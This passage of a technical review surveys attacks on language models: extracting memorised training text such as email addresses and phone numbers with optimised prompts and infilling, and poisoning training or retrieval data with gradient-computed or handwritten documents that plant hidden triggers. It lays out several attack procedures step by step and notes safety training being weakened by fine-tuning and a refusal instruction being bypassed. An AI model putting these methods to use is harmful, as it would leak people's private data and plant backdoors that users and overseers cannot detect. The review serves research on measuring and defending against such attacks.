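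The link with repetition could also have another cause, since text that people copy often may be easier to learn. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) controlled the number of copies in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*. They fine-tuned two small models on emails, then gave each model the text before a phone number. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 33.5% of the phone numbers from emails that appeared once in the training set and 73.6% of those from emails that appeared five times. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the rates were 44.8% and 94.4%.

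### Soft prompts trained on other passages

The results for longer contexts show that models hold text which a short prefix doesn't bring out. An attacker with white-box access can try to bring it out with a soft prompt, as Ozdayi, Peris and colleagues (2023) did in *Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data from Large Language Models via Prompt-Tuning*. The general procedure is:

1. Divide a set of known training passages into two groups, and cut each passage into a prefix $c_i$ and a continuation $s_i$.
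2. Put a block $Z$ of adjustable embeddings in front of every prefix in one group.
3. Follow the gradient of $-\sum_i \log p_\theta(s_i \mid Z, c_i)$ with respect to $Z$, keeping the weights fixed.
4. Put the finished $Z$ in front of the prefixes in the other group, and count how many continuations the model writes exactly.

Ozdayi and colleagues found that their soft prompts consistently raised the extraction rate, but they tested only one data set and one family of models.

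*CoSPED* (Yang, Fok and Thing, 2025) compares this method, under the name CLM, with two later ones. Ethicist, also from 2023, gives extra weight to the tokens with the highest loss. CoSPED adds further loss terms for tokens that the model often gets wrong, and chooses among several sampled continuations. All three used 100-token soft prompts on GPT-Neo 1.3B, with true prefixes of 50 tokens.

| Method | Exact 50-token continuations |
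|---|---|
| No soft prompt | 45.0% |
| CLM | 54.3% |
| Ethicist | 62.3% |
| CoSPED | 65.2% |

Some of this improvement comes from better decoding. With a soft prompt trained on the ordinary loss, greedy decoding extracted 58.7% of continuations and beam search 64.5%, almost as many as the complete method. Al Sahili and colleagues extracted 49.0% from the same model without a soft prompt, by sampling 20 continuations and keeping the most likely one. They tested 15,000 passages from the same benchmark. If the 45.0% figure comes from greedy decoding, the soft prompt adds about 14 points.

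Giving the model a longer prefix of the true text improves extraction much more than lengthening the soft prompt. In a second set of tests in *CoSPED*, a 20-token soft prompt extracted 55.7% of continuations from 50-token prefixes and 94.8% from 150-token prefixes. Lengthening the soft prompt to 100 tokens raised the rate for 50-token prefixes only to 64.5%. On Pythia 1.4B, another model trained on the Pile, the same combination extracted 51.7%.

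A soft prompt contains thousands of adjustable numbers, so it could store text. However, the attacker uses a separate set of passages to compute one soft prompt for all the test passages, so it can't contain the test continuations unless the two sets share some text. They may share a little, since the example passage in *CoSPED* comes from a standard software disclaimer that many programs include. Al Sahili and colleagues say every 100-token sequence in their subset of the benchmark appears only once in the Pile, but its last 50 tokens could appear elsewhere after a different program's name. Testing the soft prompts on similar text from outside the Pile would show how much of the output comes from the prompts rather than the model.

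### The shortest prompt that produces a passage

Schwarzschild and colleagues dropped the true prefix and allowed any prompt, but required it to be short. Their adversarial compression ratio divides the length of a passage by the length of the shortest prompt that produces it:

$$\text{ACR}(M, y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}, \qquad x^* = \arg\min_x |x| \;\text{ subject to }\; M(x) = y.$$

A training passage counts as memorised if the ratio of its length to the prompt's length, in tokens, exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The experiments use $\tau = 1$, on the reasoning that if a prompt is shorter than the passage it produces, the missing information must come from the model's weights. This threshold excludes prompts that quote the whole passage, which are at least as long as the passage itself.

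The search for the shortest prompt starts with five random tokens and runs GCG for up to 200 steps. If the model then produces the passage exactly, the search repeats with one token fewer. If it doesn't, the search adds five tokens and allows 20% more steps. The search may miss a shorter prompt, so the measured ratio can be too low but not too high, and a low ratio doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorised the passage.

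Schwarzschild and colleagues got Llama-2-7B-Chat to give a particular 16-word quotation by adding two tokens, found by search, to a request for a famous quotation. They then added a system prompt that told the model to withhold famous quotations. The plain request now failed, but a new search found another short prompt that worked. The ratio is useful to auditors mainly because a developer can't pass the test just by instructing the model to refuse.

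The same demonstration also shows a weakness, because the search put a small piece of the answer into the prompt. One of the two tokens was the opening letters of the quotation's first word, though the model still supplied nearly all of the text. The request for a famous quotation also didn't count towards the prompt's length.

### When the prompt carries the text

An optimised prompt could carry the whole text in coded form, even if the prompt is shorter than the text. Each prompt token can be any entry in the vocabulary, so with 32,000 entries a token can hold $\log_2 32{,}000 \approx 15$ bits, and twenty tokens can hold about 299 bits. Ordinary sentences contain much less information per token because they are predictable. Suppose a model has never seen a certain 50-token sentence but could encode it at 4 bits per token. The sentence would then take 200 bits, which fits in a 20-token prompt.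 The compression ratio would be 2.5, well above the threshold, even though the weights need not contain the sentence.

The model would have to decode the prompt to use this room, and nothing guarantees that it can. But optimised prompts do sometimes produce text chosen by the attacker. GCG's 20-token prompts did so for most of the AdvBench strings on Vicuna. Those strings averaged 16 tokens, so the ratio of string length to prompt length was only 0.8. The result therefore shows that prompts can force text but not that they can compress it.

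A stricter threshold takes the predictability of the text into account. Let $r$ be a reference model that has never seen the passage but predicts ordinary text well, and let $V$ be the size of the vocabulary. There are $V^m$ prompts of $m$ tokens, and with greedy decoding each produces one output. Now consider texts that each have a probability of at most $2^{-b}$ under $r$. The chance that a new text drawn from $r$ is one of these and also has an $m$-token prompt is at most

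$$V^m \cdot 2^{-b} = 2^{\,m \log_2 V - b}.$$

With $b = 200$ and $m = 10$, the limit is about $2^{-50}$, or less than one in $10^{15}$. A 10-token prompt that produces the 50-token sentence would therefore be very strong evidence that the model had learned it, provided $r$ describes new text well. With $m = 20$, the formula gives a number far above 1, so the limit is uninformative. In this example, the ratio of sentence length to prompt length must exceed about $15/4 = 3.75$ before the prompt is too short to encode the sentence.

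Schwarzschild and colleagues chose a threshold of 1 for its practical value, but they allow for others, including one based on how well another language model compresses the passage. They also note that a model can follow a short instruction to count to 1,000, which gives a very high ratio without memorisation in the usual sense. They leave such cases aside because their main concern is creative work. A threshold based on another model would mostly exclude these cases, since consecutive numbers are easy to predict.

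### What random strings and later text can show

Random strings of tokens are the simplest control, because no model has learned them, but they will almost certainly fail the test whether or not prompts can encode sentences. Each random token takes the full 15 bits, so at most one in 32,000 random strings of 21 tokens can have a 20-token prompt. In *Claudini*, most published methods couldn't force ten random tokens with a 15-token prompt. This control can catch mistakes in the procedure, but a sentence needs only about a quarter as many bits per token, so a prompt could still encode a sentence when it couldn't encode a random string of the same length.

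Text written after a model's training is a better control, because it is about as predictable as the training text and the model can't have memorised it. Schwarzschild and colleagues report that samples posted online after the training period had low ratios. Shorter prompts could probably have encoded these samples, so the result suggests that GCG doesn't find such prompts in practice. High ratios for famous quotations are then good evidence that the model learned them.

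This evidence depends on the search used. On most of the models tested, the tuned and agent-written optimisers in *Claudini* are much better than standard GCG at forcing the model to output arbitrary text. They might push the ratio for new text above 1, so auditors would have to repeat the control for each optimiser. The comparison texts should also match the disputed passage in length and style, since a news report differs from a famous quotation in more than its date. An auditor could measure many matched passages that the model never saw and check how often their ratios come close to that of the disputed passage. The auditor could also run the same search on a model that never saw the disputed passage, much as Carlini and colleagues used GPT-2.

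### Prompts optimised for uncertainty

Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, avoid the carrying problem by optimising prompts without a target text. They developed their Confusion-Inducing Attacks from an older attack that asks a model to repeat one word forever. They gave 500 such requests to Llama 2 70B, a model without chat training. It stopped repeating the word in 78% of cases, and then mostly wrote meaningless text. When it did output training text, it had just made a run of highly uncertain predictions.

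The measure of uncertainty is entropy. At position $t$, with probability $p_{t,u}$ for each token $u$,

$$H_t = -\sum_u p_{t,u} \log p_{t,u}.$$

Entropy is zero when the model assigns all the probability to one next token, and about 15 bits when 32,000 tokens are equally likely. The attack searches for a sequence of $L$ tokens that maximises the average entropy over its positions, $\frac{1}{L}\sum_t H_t$. It uses GCG for up to 200 steps, with shortlists of 64 tokens and 256 tests per step. The model then continues the finished sequence with greedy decoding.

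For each method, the team generated 500 outputs and searched for their text in public training collections. An output counted as a match if it shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with the training text and those tokens weren't mostly repetition. The table gives the percentage of outputs that were matches.

| Prompt | Llama 1 65B | Llama 2 70B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to repeat a word | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
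| Repeated end-of-text markers | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Five tokens from Wikipedia | 7.0 | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| 20 random tokens | 7.4 | 10.8 | 1.2 |
| Tokens optimised for entropy | 16.0 | 22.2 | 6.0 |

Optimised prompts succeeded about twice as often as random tokens on the two Llama models and five times as often on OLMo. But random prompts take almost no computation to make, whereas a full search tests 51,200 candidates. If outputs run to a few hundred tokens, an attacker could try thousands of random prompts with the same computation. The percentages also count outputs rather than distinct passages, so a model could score highly by repeatedly producing one well-known text, such as the psalm that Ko and colleagues show among their extracted texts.

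The team extracted much less text from chat models. To weaken their safety training, the team first fine-tuned them on questions paired with answers to other questions. The paper's introduction gives extraction rates of up to 18.8% for Llama 3 Instruct 70B and 10.6% for Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B, but these rates include 50-token matches with up to ten wrong tokens. The exact-match rates were 6.0% and 2.8%.

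On Llama 2 Chat 70B, Ko and colleagues tested the fine-tuning and the optimisation separately. Without fine-tuning, optimised and random tokens both extracted exact text in 1.2% of outputs. With fine-tuning, optimised tokens reached 3.0% and random tokens 2.4% (15 and 12 of 500 outputs). When the team allowed five wrong tokens, both reached 5.4%. Nearly all of the improvement on this model came from the fine-tuning, and the small remaining difference could be chance.

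### Sorting true extractions from false ones

Ko and colleagues could check their outputs against public collections, although the exact training data of the Llama models isn't public. An attacker who wants private text has nothing to check against and must guess which outputs are real. The usual tool for this is membership inference, which tries to tell whether a given text was in the training data.

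Al Sahili and colleagues tested eleven membership scores as ways to pick out the true continuation of a training passage. For each of 1,000 passages from the Pile, they gave GPT-Neo 1.3B the true 50-token prefix, sampled 20 continuations and ranked them with each score. The most probable continuation was correct 50.8% of the time, and the top choice of the best more elaborate score was correct 51.0% of the time. Model size mattered far more, with success rates of 19.8% at 125 million weights and 70.6% at 6 billion.

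The scores were more useful for deciding whether to believe the top guess. The best score compares the probability of a continuation with and without the true prefix, on the theory that memorised text depends heavily on its prefix. It ranked a random true extraction above a random false one 87.9% of the time, against 82.6% for plain probability. A threshold that let through 5% of the false guesses let through 40.9% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 guesses, the attacker would keep about 208 true extractions and 25 false ones, and discard 300 true ones.

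Such tests can give misleading results if the true and false texts differ in subject or vocabulary. To check for this on a larger set, the team trained a classifier using only which words each text contained, not the model's probabilities. It separated true from false 64.2% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the best score. Word choice therefore explains some, but not most, of the separation.

A guess counts as false here if it differs from the true continuation, even if it appears elsewhere in the training data. Carlini and colleagues found considerably more memorisation when they searched the whole training set for each output, so some of the "false" guesses may be real training text. Membership scores also can't settle whether an optimised prompt itself supplied the text, because the search for that prompt has already raised the text's probability.

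### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with a text in which some tokens are masked and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides rather than writing from left to right. An attacker can therefore supply text from both before and after the missing passage, without optimising a prompt.

Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, trained a diffusion model and an ordinary left-to-right model, each with 1.1 billion weights, on the same data. They fine-tuned both on the Enron emails, a public collection of company correspondence, and gave each the 100 tokens before an email address. They counted an address as extractable if the model had at least a 50% chance of producing it within 10,000 attempts. Of 3,000 addresses, 213 were extractable from the left-to-right model and 16 from the diffusion model.

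The diffusion model reproduced no addresses when it filled in the whole address in one step, because it chooses the tokens within a step independently. Suppose two masked tokens should read either "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability. If the model fills both at once, it produces "New York" a quarter of the time, because it may combine "New" with "Angeles". If it fills one and then the other, it produces "New York" half the time. Luo and colleagues prove that, for a fixed filling order, splitting the work into smaller steps never lowers the probability of exact recovery, provided that extra correct context never makes the remaining tokens less likely. With LLaDA-8B, a larger diffusion model, filling in one token per step instead of the whole address at once raised the number of extractable addresses from 9 to 179.

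These tests showed the model only the text before each address. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) varied which parts the attacker shows the model. They fine-tuned LLaDA-8B on passages from the Pile, then gave it 50 tokens of a 100-token sequence. It restored the rest exactly in 0.18% of cases when the 50 tokens came from the beginning, and in 0.41% when half came from each end. With 50 tokens scattered at random, it filled in 56% of the missing tokens correctly but completed only 0.37% of the sequences exactly. A high share of correct tokens is therefore weak evidence of memorisation when the model can infer many of them from the surrounding words.

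The rates were much higher when only a short private detail was missing. Wang and Asokan consider an attacker who obtains a redacted copy of the training data and asks the model to fill the gaps. LLaDA, fine-tuned on Enron emails, recovered 40.5% of email addresses when it used the text on both sides of the gap, compared with 16.3% from the preceding text alone. Llama-2-7B, a left-to-right model, recovered 35.9% from the preceding text alone and 49.9% when the attacker sampled 16 candidates and used the text after the gap to choose among them. Llama-2-7B therefore leaked more addresses than LLaDA in both settings.

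As a control, Wang and Asokan ran LLaDA without the fine-tuning, and it recovered only 1.4% of the addresses and 0.3% of the phone numbers. But fine-tuning on one company's emails also teaches a model how that company forms addresses from employees' names, so the model might work out an address it never saw. Phone numbers are harder to guess, so the fine-tuned model's recovery of 28.9% of them is stronger evidence of memorisation. Luo and colleagues instead compared the Enron emails with unseen spam from another collection. Their diffusion model gave the Enron text higher probabilities, but spam also differs from office correspondence in style. In both studies, Enron emails left out of the fine-tuning would have been a closer match.

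## Training experiments with poisons computed from gradients

Unlike an extraction attack, a poisoning attack has to begin before the victim trains the model. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning, where the attacker also controls the training procedure and supplies the finished model. A data poisoner controls only some of the training text, although many papers assume that the attacker knows how the victim will train the model.

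### A search with a training run inside it

The attacker's problem has two levels:

$$\min_P\; L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta^*(P)\big), \qquad \theta^*(P) = \arg\min_\theta\, L_{\text{train}}(D \cup P;\, \theta).$$

The inner problem is the victim's ordinary training on the clean data $D$ and the poisons $P$, and the outer problem is the attacker's choice of $P$. To measure $L_{\text{adv}}$, the attacker writes examples of the behaviour they want, such as negative reviews of a certain film, labelled "positive".

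Testing a candidate poison requires training a model, rather than running it once as in a jailbreak search. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) used 128 hours of graphics-processor time to train a model with 1.4 billion weights on 10 billion tokens. At that rate, the 256,000 tests in a standard GCG run would take about 33 million hours.

A gradient would remove the need for most of these tests, but the exact one is hard to compute. The poisons affect the attacker's loss only through the final weights, which depend on every step of training. Write $g(\theta_t, P)$ for the gradient of the training loss at step $t$, so that one step of size $\eta$ is $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g(\theta_t, P)$. Let $S_t = d\theta_t/dP$ be the sensitivity of the weights to the poisons. Differentiating the step gives

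$$S_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\, S_t - \eta\, \frac{\partial g}{\partial P}.$$

The last term is the poisons' direct effect on the current step. The term before it carries forward their effect on all earlier steps. $H_t$ is the Hessian, a table of how fast each slope changes as each weight changes. Backpropagating through the whole run requires the weights from every step. For the model above, that means about 9,500 sets of weights, or 27 terabytes at two bytes per weight. A program can store fewer sets and recompute the rest, but this takes longer.

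A model with a single weight $w$, starting at 0, shows how the effect builds up. Let the loss on the poison be $\frac{1}{2}(w - z)^2$, so that training pulls $w$ towards a value $z$ that the attacker chooses. With $\eta = 0.1$, raising $z$ by 1 raises $w$ by 0.1 after one step, 0.19 after two and about 0.65 after ten, and the increase approaches 1 as training continues.

### Approximating the gradient

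An attacker can pretend that training lasts only one or a few steps, which researchers call unrolling. In the one-weight example, unrolling one step gives the right direction but only a tenth of the final effect. In a real network, later steps can also change the direction.

Let $g_{\text{adv}}$ be the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the weights, and $g_P$ the gradient of the training loss on the poison. After one step on the poison alone,

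$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta - \eta\, g_P) \;\approx\; L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \eta\; g_{\text{adv}} \cdot g_P.$$

The poison therefore works best when its gradient has a large dot product with the attacker's. Gradient matching uses nearly the same quantity but ignores the lengths of the two gradients:

$$\cos(g_{\text{adv}}, g_P) = \frac{g_{\text{adv}} \cdot g_P}{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\,\|g_P\|}.$$

Suppose the text the attacker wants the model to learn has the gradient $(3,4)$. The table compares four candidate poisons, with a step size of 0.1.

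| Candidate's gradient | Cosine similarity | Predicted change in the attacker's loss |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 1 | −5 |
| (5, 0) | 0.6 | −1.5 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 1 | −0.25 |

Training on the target text would lower the loss by 2.5. The candidate with the gradient $(6,8)$ points the same way as the target gradient and is twice as long, so it would lower the loss by twice as much. The candidate with $(4,-3)$ is perpendicular to the target gradient and would leave the loss unchanged. A candidate with $(0.3, 0.4)$ has the same cosine similarity to the target gradient as $(6,8)$, but the attacker would need ten copies of it to match one copy of the target text.

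Improving a poison by gradient matching requires the gradient of a gradient, but only at one set of weights, so the attacker can skip the training run. However, the victim's weights pass through thousands of other values during training, where the poison's gradient may no longer point in the same direction as the gradient of the attacker's objective.

Influence functions estimate where the weights will settle once training has finished. If an attacker edits one of $n$ training examples and thereby changes its gradient by $\Delta g$, the weights move by roughly

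$$\Delta\theta \approx -\frac{1}{n}\, H^{-1}\, \Delta g.$$

The inverse Hessian accounts for how sharply the loss on the other training data rises as each weight changes. Suppose this loss curves four times as sharply along the second of two weights as along the first, so that $H$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 4. If $g_{\text{adv}} = (3,4)$, the plain dot product gives a poison gradient of $(0,5)$ a score of 20 and one of $(5,0)$ a score of 15. Including $H^{-1}$ changes the scores to 5 and 15, which reverses the order. For the one-weight model, this method gives the exact final effect of 1, because the loss there is quadratic.

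Neural networks have far less regular losses. The Hessian of a model with eight million weights also has 64 trillion entries, so researchers can only approximate it. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), several studies found that influence estimates for language models can correspond weakly to the actual effect of removing or reweighting the data.

The remaining option is to compute the gradient through the whole training run, which is called a metagradient. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) applies this to a 12-epoch run on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The attacker aimed only to lower the classifier's accuracy and could corrupt 1,000 of the 40,000 training images. Accuracy fell from about 92% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches on clean data. The best earlier attack lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point when the poisons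 had to be valid images.

To make the metagradient useful, the researchers had altered the training procedure so that its outcome varied smoothly with the data. A real victim wouldn't make this change, but the finished poisons still reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6% under the ordinary procedure. This is the best evidence that solving the two-level problem more exactly makes stronger poisons, though it concerns images, a small network and general damage rather than a chosen behaviour.

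### Poisons that never mention the trigger

The same two-level problem appeared in work on language five years earlier. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, wanted a phrase such as a film title to make a classifier label any sentence as positive. An attacker could do this by adding negative sentences that contain the title and labelling them "positive", but a victim who noticed the fault could find them by searching for the title. The team therefore computed poisons that shared no token with the trigger phrase:

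1. Start with a negative sentence that contains the phrase, and label it "positive".
2. Unroll one training step and compute the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to each token's embedding in the poison.
3. Shortlist the 50 most promising tokens for a position, compute the attacker's loss after a training step with each of them, and keep the best.
4. Repeat until every token of the phrase has gone.

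The attacker doesn't know the victim's weights or which other examples will share a batch with the poison. To allow for this, Wallace and his co-authors averaged the gradient over random batches and over several unpoisoned models, trained from different random seeds and stopped at different points in training.

To test the poisons, researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on 67,439 labelled phrases and sentences. With 50 computed poisons (0.07% of the data), the classifier labelled 49% of negative sentences about a James Bond film as positive. With 50 poisons that contained the film's title, the figure was 100%. Accuracy on other text fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

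For text generation, the team fine-tuned a small language model on about 50,000 Reddit comments and tried to make it write negative sentences about the iPhone. With 150 computed poisons, nearly 20% of its continuations were negative. The team also trained a German–English translation model from scratch on 160,239 sentence pairs and tried to make it mistranslate "iced coffee" as "hot coffee". Up to 150 poisons, including repeats, caused the mistranslation more than 40% of the time, though here the poisons could contain the word "coffee". More than 30 poisons with the full phrase caused it every time.

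The team compared its computed poisons with unpoisoned training and with poisons that name the trigger. Neither comparison shows how much the gradient contributes. Some of the poisons for the iPhone attack were readable complaints about phones in which other names replaced "Apple iPhone". A person could write complaints about rival phones without computing anything, and these might also make the model more negative about the iPhone. Comparing the computed poisons with such sentences would show how much the gradient adds to the choice of words.

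### Teaching a secret that is absent from the data

Bouaziz and colleagues moved the problem to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. They used poisons defensively, to let the owner of a data set tell whether someone has trained a model on it. The owner plants poisons that teach the model a secret reply to a secret prompt. Neither the prompt nor the reply appears in the data, so a filter that stops the model from repeating its training text wouldn't block the reply.

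The secret prompt is 256 random tokens, and the reply is one, five or ten random tokens. The owner computes the gradient that would teach a trained model to give this reply to the prompt, then searches for training sequences of ordinary length whose gradient points in the same direction. She searches over tokens using the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, as GBDA does, and samples actual tokens at the end.

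Bouaziz and colleagues trained new models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion weights from scratch on the poisoned data. The poisons made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. To test a model, the team gave it the secret prompt and counted how many tokens of the secret reply were among its $\ell$ most likely predictions, each time supplying the secret tokens that came before. For a model that never saw the poisons, the chance that a given random token is among these predictions is $\ell/V$, where the vocabulary size $V$ is about 49,000, so the team could calculate the probability of a false alarm.

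For the largest model, with four secrets of five tokens each, that probability was about $10^{-55}$. That corresponds to roughly 17 of the 20 secret tokens appearing among the top 20 guesses, which leaves no serious doubt that the poisons taught the model the secrets. It is weaker evidence of what the model would write, because a token among the top 20 may still be unlikely. Bouaziz and his co-authors do show one case in which a poisoned model writes the secret reply, but not after other prompts.

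Planting the secret prompt and reply directly in the data worked better than computing poisons. But the computed poisons worked better than a cruder indirect method, which puts single tokens of the prompt and reply together in random sequences. On the model with 360 million weights, the false-alarm probability was as low as $10^{-14}$ for the computed poisons and $10^{-4}$ at best for the paired tokens. The computed poisons therefore contain something more useful than simple pairings of words.

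The poisons also worked on models of other sizes. Bouaziz and colleagues computed poisons for four one-token secrets on each size of model and used them against the smallest. With ten guesses allowed, poisons from the small, medium and large models got one, two and three hits out of four. The false-alarm probabilities, which are the chances of getting at least that many hits by luck, were $8.1 \times 10^{-4}$, $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ and $3.4 \times 10^{-11}$. The paper concludes that larger models produce more effective poisons, but these large differences in probability come from only one extra hit at each step up in size.

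All three models use the same tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens) and the same general design. It is unclear whether the poisons would work on a model with a different tokenizer, and there is reason to doubt it, because the same text would reach the model as different tokens. The poisons are also unreadable, and a standard quality classifier flagged every one of them, so the tampering is detectable even though the secret is well hidden.

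### Editing documents that are already there

An attacker who changes existing documents may attract less notice than one who adds strange new ones. In 2017 Koh and Liang used influence functions to alter two training images at a time and flipped 77% of a classifier's test labels on the simple task of telling dogs from fish. *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to larger sets of edits and to language models. The attack uses influence functions both to find the documents that most affect the chosen behaviour and to compute how to change them.

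The first experiment used a small image network trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. For each test image and target class, the researchers altered 100 training images (0.2%), went back to the weights from the ninth of ten epochs, and repeated the last epoch. The probability of the target class rose in all 2,000 trials, and the target became the network's top answer in 37% of them, up from 10%. The starting figure was 10% because the ten target classes tried for each image included the one the network already chose. Among the remaining pairs, the top answer changed to the target class in about 30%. Adding 100 copies of the test image with the wrong label was usually a stronger attack, though the edits matched it in some trials.

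The effect was smaller on text. Rosser and his co-authors trained a model with eight million weights on 2.12 million short children's stories, then tried to make it predict one animal in place of another, such as "cat" instead of "bee". They changed about 19 tokens in each of 100 stories and repeated the last 1,000 training steps, which cover 64,000 stories. The target animal's probability usually rose, and rose more than the probabilities of other animals, but it overtook the correct animal's probability at only 0.1% of the positions tested.

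The edits were odd. In one story, the search removed the word "cat" and added "bee" and "hive", although the goal was to make the model say "cat". A person trying to plant the same error would more likely do the opposite. It isn't clear whether these edits were an unintuitive way to reach the goal or a result of errors in the approximation.

A simpler language task shows more clearly when the method fails. Rosser and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 million weights to encode text by shifting each letter a given number of places. They then tried to make it use the wrong shift, this time by altering embeddings directly, which a real attacker could not do through text. In one case the wrong shift's probability rose more than any other's, but the model still gave the correct one a high probability. Across many pairs of shifts, the edits mostly strengthened errors the model was already prone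 to make. This suggests that influence-based poisoning can strengthen a model's existing tendencies but is less able to reverse something the model has learned well.

The edits transferred only weakly to another type of network. In image experiments, the team computed edits on one type and trained a different type on the edited images. Some pairs of classes showed substantial effects, but the published comparison gives only the best result from three test images for each pair. The effects also faded when the team retrained for longer. Rosser and his co-authors see no good evidence that the current attacks would survive a full pre-training run or the later stages of training.

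### When the gradient chooses only the trigger

*Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Qiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested a simpler attack on the largest models in this line of work. It used a search much like GCG to choose a trigger word, then added the word to the end of 40 fine-tuning examples, about 1% of the data. The search uses gradients from the model before the attack to find a word that already pushes the model towards the attacker's chosen answer. Fine-tuning then strengthens the word's effect. The search does not predict the effect of training on the poisons, so it solves the same one-level problem as a jailbreak search.

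The team attacked two LLaMA2 models and two Flan-T5 models, with 3 to 13 billion weights. It also tried a handwritten trigger, the meaningless letters "cf". The table gives the poisoned models' percentage accuracy when the trigger is present, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. Without an attack, every model correctly labelled more than 94% of the negative reviews and at least 91% of the requests.

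| Model | Negative reviews, "cf" | Negative reviews, computed trigger | Sorting requests by topic, "cf" | Sorting requests by topic, computed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7b | 3.1 | 16.1 | 38.6 | 16.4 |
| LLaMA2-13b | 17.3 | 2.9 | 41.2 | 17.4 |
| Flan-T5-3b | 97.6 | 8.0 | 88.4 | 31.2 |
| Flan-T5-11b | 96.1 | 7.5 | 91.4 | 22.0 |

On the Flan-T5 models, nearly all of the attack's effect came from the computed trigger, because 40 examples with "cf" had almost no effect. On LLaMA2-7b, "cf" did better than the computed trigger on reviews. On the topic task, an attack that used another language model to write the poisoned replies did slightly better on both LLaMA2 models. Qiang and colleagues' claim that their attack caused the largest drops in accuracy is therefore wrong for these LLaMA2 cases.

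Part of the computed trigger's success may not come from poisoning. The search chose a word that steers the model before any poisoning, so the word might also lower a clean model's accuracy. Adding the trigger to a clean model's inputs would measure this effect. The team also tested transfer by using the trigger computed on LLaMA2-7b against LLaMA2-13b, where it did even better on reviews. But the two models belong to the same family, and the attacker still had to poison the larger model's fine-tuning data.

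### Documents that a model looks up

Some attacks called poisoning involve no training. A search-assisted model searches a collection for documents related to a question and adds them to its prompt before answering. Anyone who can add to the collection can try to write a document that the search will pick. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues computed such documents using the kind of token swaps that HotFlip introduced.

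The search component, or retriever, usually turns the question $q$ and every document $d$ into embeddings $E(q)$ and $E(d)$ and ranks documents by their dot products. The attacker collects a set $Q$ of likely questions and looks for a document that scores well on all of them:

$$\max_d\; \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} E(q) \cdot E(d).$$

The retriever's weights stay fixed, so testing a candidate takes only one run of the retriever, and the gradient is as easy to compute as in a jailbreak search. For example, take two questions with the embeddings $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$, and two legitimate documents whose embeddings match them exactly. Each legitimate document scores 10 on its own question. A computed document with the embedding $(4,4)$ scores 16 on both questions and replaces the legitimate documents as the top result. It scores higher partly because its embedding is longer. Under cosine similarity,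 which ignores length, it would score 0.89 on each question, while the matching legitimate document would score 1.

Once a document reaches the prompt, it must still change the answer. It can do this without gradients, using either a plain false statement or hidden instructions, which are a form of prompt injection. An attacker can also raise a document's score by hand, by opening it with the question they expect users to ask. Gradients are most useful for covering many questions with a few documents, including questions the attacker can't predict word for word.

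These attacks avoid the main difficulties of poisoning a model's training. The attacker doesn't have to anticipate a training run, and later safety training can't erase the document. But the attack depends on the retriever, and it ends once someone deletes the document or retrains the retriever so that it no longer ranks the document highly. The success of these attacks therefore isn't evidence about whether anyone can optimise training data.

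### How far the results answer the sceptics

The secret-reply experiment refutes a literal reading of the claim by Rando and his co-authors that nobody has a way to optimise poisons for language models. In it, Bouaziz and colleagues optimised text that taught new models, trained from different starting weights, something the text never stated. Wallace and his co-authors had already optimised such text for fine-tuning, including the fine-tuning of a small text generator.

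Where researchers compared computed poisons with text that simply demonstrates the behaviour, the demonstrations were generally more effective. An attacker would therefore have reason to compute poisons only to hide the behaviour from someone inspecting the data. But many computed poisons look strange, which makes them easy to filter out. When Wallace and colleagues ranked 6,970 training sentences from least to most probable under a language model, the first 622 included 18 of the 50 poisons. Checking those 622 would miss most of the poisons, but it would catch about four times as many as checking the same number at random. The unreadable pre-training poisons were much easier to filter out. None of these experiments produced a computed poison for a language model that both read naturally and worked as well as a plain demonstration.

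The experiments are also limited in model size. The largest language model to learn from text optimised for its effect on training had 1.4 billion weights, and the 13-billion-weight result concerns only the choice of a trigger word. None of the pre-training experiments went on to instruction tuning and safety training, either of which might overwrite a planted behaviour, so Rando's concern about poisons that must survive several stages still stands. The number of handwritten poisons needed stays nearly constant as models and data grow, but these experiments don't establish whether the same is true of computed poisons.

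Researchers also still lack a good explanation of why some poisons work. Wallace and his co-authors tested whether a poison succeeds when the model represents it much like text that contains the trigger. They found that, before poisoning, the model represented many of their poisons as further from such text than ordinary training examples were. Gradient matching suggests a different explanation, based on the direction in which a poison moves the weights, but it measures that direction at only one moment in one model. To test this explanation, someone could record the cosine throughout a victim's training and see whether it predicts which secrets the model learns.

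## Training experiments with poisons written by hand

The simplest poison is a document that demonstrates the behaviour the attacker wants, which can be written without computing gradients. Poisons computed with gradients usually did worse than these demonstrations, so an attacker who doesn't mind leaving visible evidence mainly needs to know how many documents to write. Researchers had usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

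### A near-constant number of documents

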